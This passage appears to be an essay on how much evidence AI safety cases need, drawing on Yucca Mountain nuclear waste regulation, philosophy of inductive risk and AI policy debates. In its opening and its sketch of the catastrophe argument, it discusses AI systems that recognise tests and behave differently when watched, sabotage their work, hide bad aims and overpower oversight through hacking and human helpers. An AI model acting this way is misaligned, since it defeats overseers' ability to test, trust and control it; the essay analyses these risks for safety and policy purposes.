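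But suppose both tests work only if a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is watching. Of the 20 unsafe systems that passed the first test, 15 recognise tests and will pass every one, while the other five passed by luck. The second test catches nearly all of those five and none of the 15, so a system that passes both has about an 87% chance of being safe. A hundred more tests of this kind would leave that chance at about 87%. One examination of the systems' internals that caught 12 of the 15 would raise it to about 97%.

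A buried nuclear waste repository typically has several barriers, such as glass that holds the waste, a metal container and the surrounding rock. In *Final thoughts*, Ewing and Grambow (2025) argue that raising a repository's calculated safety margin from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000 makes nobody more confident in it, but that adding another working barrier can. They add that redundant barriers aren't necessarily independent. How fast the glass dissolves depends on how fast water gets through the rock, so one mistake about water could make the estimates for both barriers wrong.

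A simple way to check a safety case is to remove one barrier and see what is left. *Standards & Regulations for the Geologic Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (Ewing, 2011) gives the example of a canister that should last 5,000 years under a standard that covers 2,000. Ewing would still require the repository to meet the limit without the canister. Readers of an AI safety case can do something similar by crossing out one assumption, such as that the model doesn't recognise tests, along with every piece of evidence that relies on it. If almost nothing remains, the pieces of evidence listed in the case amount to a single line of evidence.

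### Putting the argument for catastrophe to the test

Barrett and colleagues also applied their method to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone. They produced a sketch, not a full case. It set out what supports each of the argument's four claims:

| Claim | Support | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Current techniques can reach superintelligence | Test scores have risen with computing power and data | The trend may stop before superintelligence |
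| Its goals won't be compatible with human survival | In experiments, AI systems have learned the wrong goal, and nobody can list all the goals a model has learned | The experiments used narrow systems, and experts dispute whether the results extend to language models |
| It will overpower human oversight | Analyses of how an AI could gain influence through hacking, money and human helpers | Much of this work hasn't appeared in peer-reviewed journals |
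| The first lethal failure will be final | A capable system with bad aims would have reason to hide them until it could win | This is mostly reasoning about a system nobody has seen |

The team therefore stated the argument clearly and found some evidence for every part. It also examined the argument's simplifications and judged several "true enough" to use, including the assumption that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning seek power. That judgment seems generous, because many of the book's critics would deny that these systems seek power.

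Barrett and colleagues got stuck on the defeaters when sketching the case. They suspected that nobody could dismiss all the serious ones, which would make it impossible to finish the case with a statement of how much doubt remains, but they didn't work through them one by one. They also ran out of time to write a test of whether a head of government understood the argument well enough to act on it.

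The book's practical proposal has less support than its warning. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty against building superintelligence. To justify it, they also need to show that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now. Barrett and colleagues found that the book argues far less fully for these claims. It also leaves out some alternatives, such as a country acting alone or developers switching to safer training methods.

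Barrett and colleagues note that even an unfinished argument for catastrophe can serve as a defeater for the claim that advanced AI will be safe enough. To dismiss the argument, an optimist must refute at least one of its four claims, using evidence that is just as indirect. If neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends on which side had the burden of proof.

### A code of evidence for safety research

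Better research would help both sides. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for AI safety research. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, report failures as well as successes, match the strength of each claim to its evidence and keep a running list of what they don't know. They would also commission at least one independent team to try to refute each major safety claim. Reviewers would score a paper from 0 to 2 on each principle. A high score would mean that outsiders can check what the researchers said about a system, not that the system is safe.

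In a pilot, Navaie looked for signs of such practices in ten papers on alignment. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, and four reported worst-case or adversarial tests. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. One person coded all the papers. With a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing any of these outside checks could be as high as 27.8%, at 95% confidence.

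Another reason for caution is that a paper can't cite a replication that other researchers carry out after it is published. The pilot is fair evidence that authors seldom arrange outside checks before they publish, which the code would require them to do, but it is weaker evidence that nobody ever checks their results.

Navaie also wants the requirements for evidence to be stricter when the possible failure is more severe and harder to reverse. This seems right, but it leaves open how much stricter they should be and who should decide. American regulators had to settle both questions when they wrote a safety standard for nuclear waste.

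### A legal test for a million-year forecast

The US government planned to bury up to 70,000 metric tons of radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Some of it would stay dangerous for longer than humans have existed. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled that for 10,000 years the repository must not expose a person living nearby to more than 15 millirem of radiation a year, roughly a twentieth of the natural dose in the United States.

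Nobody could test such a forecast, so the rules asked for a "reasonable expectation" that the repository would comply. The NRC's *Reasonable expectation* defines this as the commission being satisfied on the full record before it. The definition requires "less than absolute proof" because absolute proof is impossible over such periods. Analysts still may not leave out something important merely because it is hard to measure.

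The commission would judge compliance by the average of the projected doses, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *What is a reasonable expectation?* (2012). An average gives some weight to unlikely disasters but can still hide them. Suppose that 99 of 100 computer runs give a dose of 1 millirem and one gives 5,000. The average is about 51 millirem, which would pass a limit of 100 even though one run gave 50 times that limit.

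Nevada challenged the 10,000-year period in court. Congress had told the EPA to base its standard on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy had found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years, since the greatest risk might come hundreds of thousands of years later. It thought analysts could assess the site for about a million years. The EPA replied that computer models might not give meaningful results over such periods. The D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year period in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004) because the agency had rejected the advice it was supposed to follow.

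As the EPA points out, the court did not find that the standard failed to protect people. The court also did not rule on "reasonable expectation". Nevada had complained that the phrase was weaker than the "reasonable assurance" that the NRC requires elsewhere, but the commission's lawyers said the two meant the same thing, and Nevada accepted that.

The EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) kept the 15-millirem dose limit for the first 10,000 years and added a 100-millirem limit for the period from then up to a million years. Ewing, who had reviewed the project's science, thought it odd to respond to uncertainty by allowing a higher dose. He also found that the Academy's advice to assess a repository up to the time of greatest risk had a perverse result. A badly designed repository leaks early, so its risk peaks early and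 regulators would stop assessing it sooner than a well-designed one.

Ewing objected mainly to the calculation itself, which linked dozens of models, from the corrosion of metal to earthquakes and the future climate, to estimate the dose to a person 18 kilometres away. That requires knowing where people will live and what they will do in a million years, which he called "a fantasy". Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher of science, similarly complained that the experts who assessed the site often gave judgements without limits of error and tended to be overconfident.

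Ewing wanted two standards of proof. For the first few thousand years, engineers would calculate doses and show that several barriers each work. For later periods, geologists would base their case on the rock and explain what should happen to each long-lived radioactive element. Ewing and Grambow say dose calculations "are not predictions", but that people can still have good reason to trust them as upper limits. In clay, for example, scientists can see how slowly soluble substances have moved over millions of years.

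The regulators at first set separate minimum standards for parts of a repository, such as the waste package, but dropped them for Yucca Mountain. According to the D.C. Circuit, the NRC explained that estimates for the parts shared many uncertainties with the estimate for the whole, so they might not provide independent assurance. A regulator who asked for separate evidence about an AI model's aims and its safeguards could have the same problem if both kinds of evidence shared a weak point.

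Forecasters of AI safety also choose a time horizon, though usually a much shorter one. A company that promises six months of safety may be right, but the greatest risk may come from what it builds after that. A ten-year promise would cover that period, but it would be unsupported unless the company had some evidence about the models it will have in ten years.

### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that science alone can't settle how much evidence a claim needs. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. It has five premises and a conclusion:

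1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
5. How bad it would be is a question of values.
6. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

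Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be faulty. People would want stronger evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles work.

A small formula makes the fourth premise precise. Let p be the probability that an AI system will cause some harm unless the government restricts it. H is the cost of the harm and R is the cost of a needless restriction. If a restriction would certainly prevent the harm, it is the better bet when:

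p × H > (1 − p) × R, which means p > R / (R + H)

| How much worse the harm is than a needless restriction | Restrict if its probability is above |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 100 times worse | About 1% |
| A million times worse | About one in a million |

Two ministers who agree on every fact and both put p at 5% can therefore make opposite decisions without either being wrong about the science.

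Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She pointed out that scientists also risk error before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods and classify data. In her best-known example, pathologists looked at the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours risks overstating the danger, and leaving them out risks understating it.

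AI testers sometimes have to classify ambiguous results. Suppose an agent clearly sabotages its work in 10 of 10,000 transcripts and does something ambiguous in another 30. The failure rate is 0.1% or 0.4%, depending on whether the testers count the ambiguous cases as sabotage. A minister who sees only the final figure can't tell that it depends on the testers' judgment.

Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists should give the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. The same batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and a scientist who declares it safe can't have applied the right standard for both. If she reports the probability that it is contaminated, each user can apply their own standard.

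Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists only assign probabilities to hypotheses and don't accept them. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and so must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a claim about it. That may be true of a scientist's private beliefs, but a panel that publishes a report still has to decide when its estimate is good enough to publish.

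Gregor Betz proposed a way to avoid this problem in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). Scientists can hedge a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it, for example by giving a wide range or saying only that something is possible. A panel that can't defend "2%" may be able to defend "between 0.1% and 30%". But a hedged claim can become too vague to help anyone, like the UN panel's "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

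Jeffrey and Betz seem to me mostly right about an advisory panel's headline findings. If the panel declares future AI "safe enough", it has decided on the minister's behalf how to weigh the harm against the restriction. If it gives her a range and its reasons, she can do the weighing, and voters can hold her responsible for it. Douglas's point still applies to the work behind those findings, but testers can reduce the problem by publishing the ambiguous cases. Jeffrey's solution isn't available to a company that has to decide whether to release a model. The company can hedge its report, but on any given day it must either release the model to a particular group or withhold it, so it has to treat some level of evidence as enough.

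### Who has to prove what

Governments can make two mistakes about future AI. They can restrict something that would have done no harm, or fail to prevent a harm that a restriction would have stopped. Barrett and colleagues note that an unnecessary treaty against superintelligence could, among other harms, delay cures for cancer and fusion power, and weaken members' position against countries that don't join. The opposite mistake could lead to human extinction. They also note that a country could later leave the treaty, or join after first staying out. Nobody can reverse an extinction, which is a good reason to lean towards caution while the evidence is weak.

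However, waiting also has risks, and a government that examines only the risks of acting will nearly always find a reason not to act. Scientific American reported that Ewing and a colleague, Macfarlane, opposed a hasty decision on Yucca Mountain and quoted Thomas Jefferson: "Delay is preferable to error." But the waste remains during any delay. *Challenges in Uncertainty and the Science of Nuclear Waste Disposal* contrasts the effort put into predicting the repository's behaviour over thousands of centuries with the lack of any risk assessment for leaving the waste above ground for the next few generations.

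*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argues that scientific understanding, not hype, should guide AI policy. It also calls for policy to produce more evidence, for instance through testing before release, more disclosure by companies, and legal protection for outside researchers who look for faults.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a demand for strong evidence can lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. Harms that are new or hard to measure will always have less research behind them. They pointed out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They proposed 15 regulatory goals to help governments find and study risks.

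The comparison with tobacco is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but not a reason to think that a particular AI risk is real. By 1965 scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry disputed it. There is no comparable body of evidence for a catastrophe caused by a future AI system.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest, since both support rules that make companies disclose and test more. They differ mainly in emphasis, over what a government should do during the evidence dilemma, when it can't yet know whether a risk is serious. Part of the answer is that some rules need more evidence than others. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and a ban would certainly prevent it but would cost $100 billion if it proved needless. The ban is worth having only if the disaster is more than 50% likely. A rule on reporting incidents might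 cost $10 million and prevent only one such disaster in a hundred. It is worth having if the disaster is more than about 1% likely, and the government would also learn from the reports whether the ban was needed.

For decisions with more at stake, the burden should usually fall on the developer, because the developer has most of the evidence. A regulator can't read a company's internal transcripts or examine an unreleased model unless the company lets it. Nuclear regulation already works this way. Westinghouse, for example, had to make the case for its AP1000 reactor before anyone could build one under the design's certificate. The danger is that a government asks for something no developer could ever supply, such as proof that a general-purpose system will never fail, which would amount to a ban. If a government wants a ban, it should say so and defend the cost. Otherwise, it needs something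 like the "reasonable expectation" test, which asks for less than proof but makes the decision and the record public.

The rules for Yucca Mountain changed while scientists were still studying the site. Ewing thought this gave the impression, perhaps a fair one, that officials had adjusted the standard to make up for the site's weaknesses, and he recommended finishing the standard before choosing a site. An AI regulator could likewise publish its threshold, its time horizon and the evidence it will accept before it knows which company's model it will be assessing.
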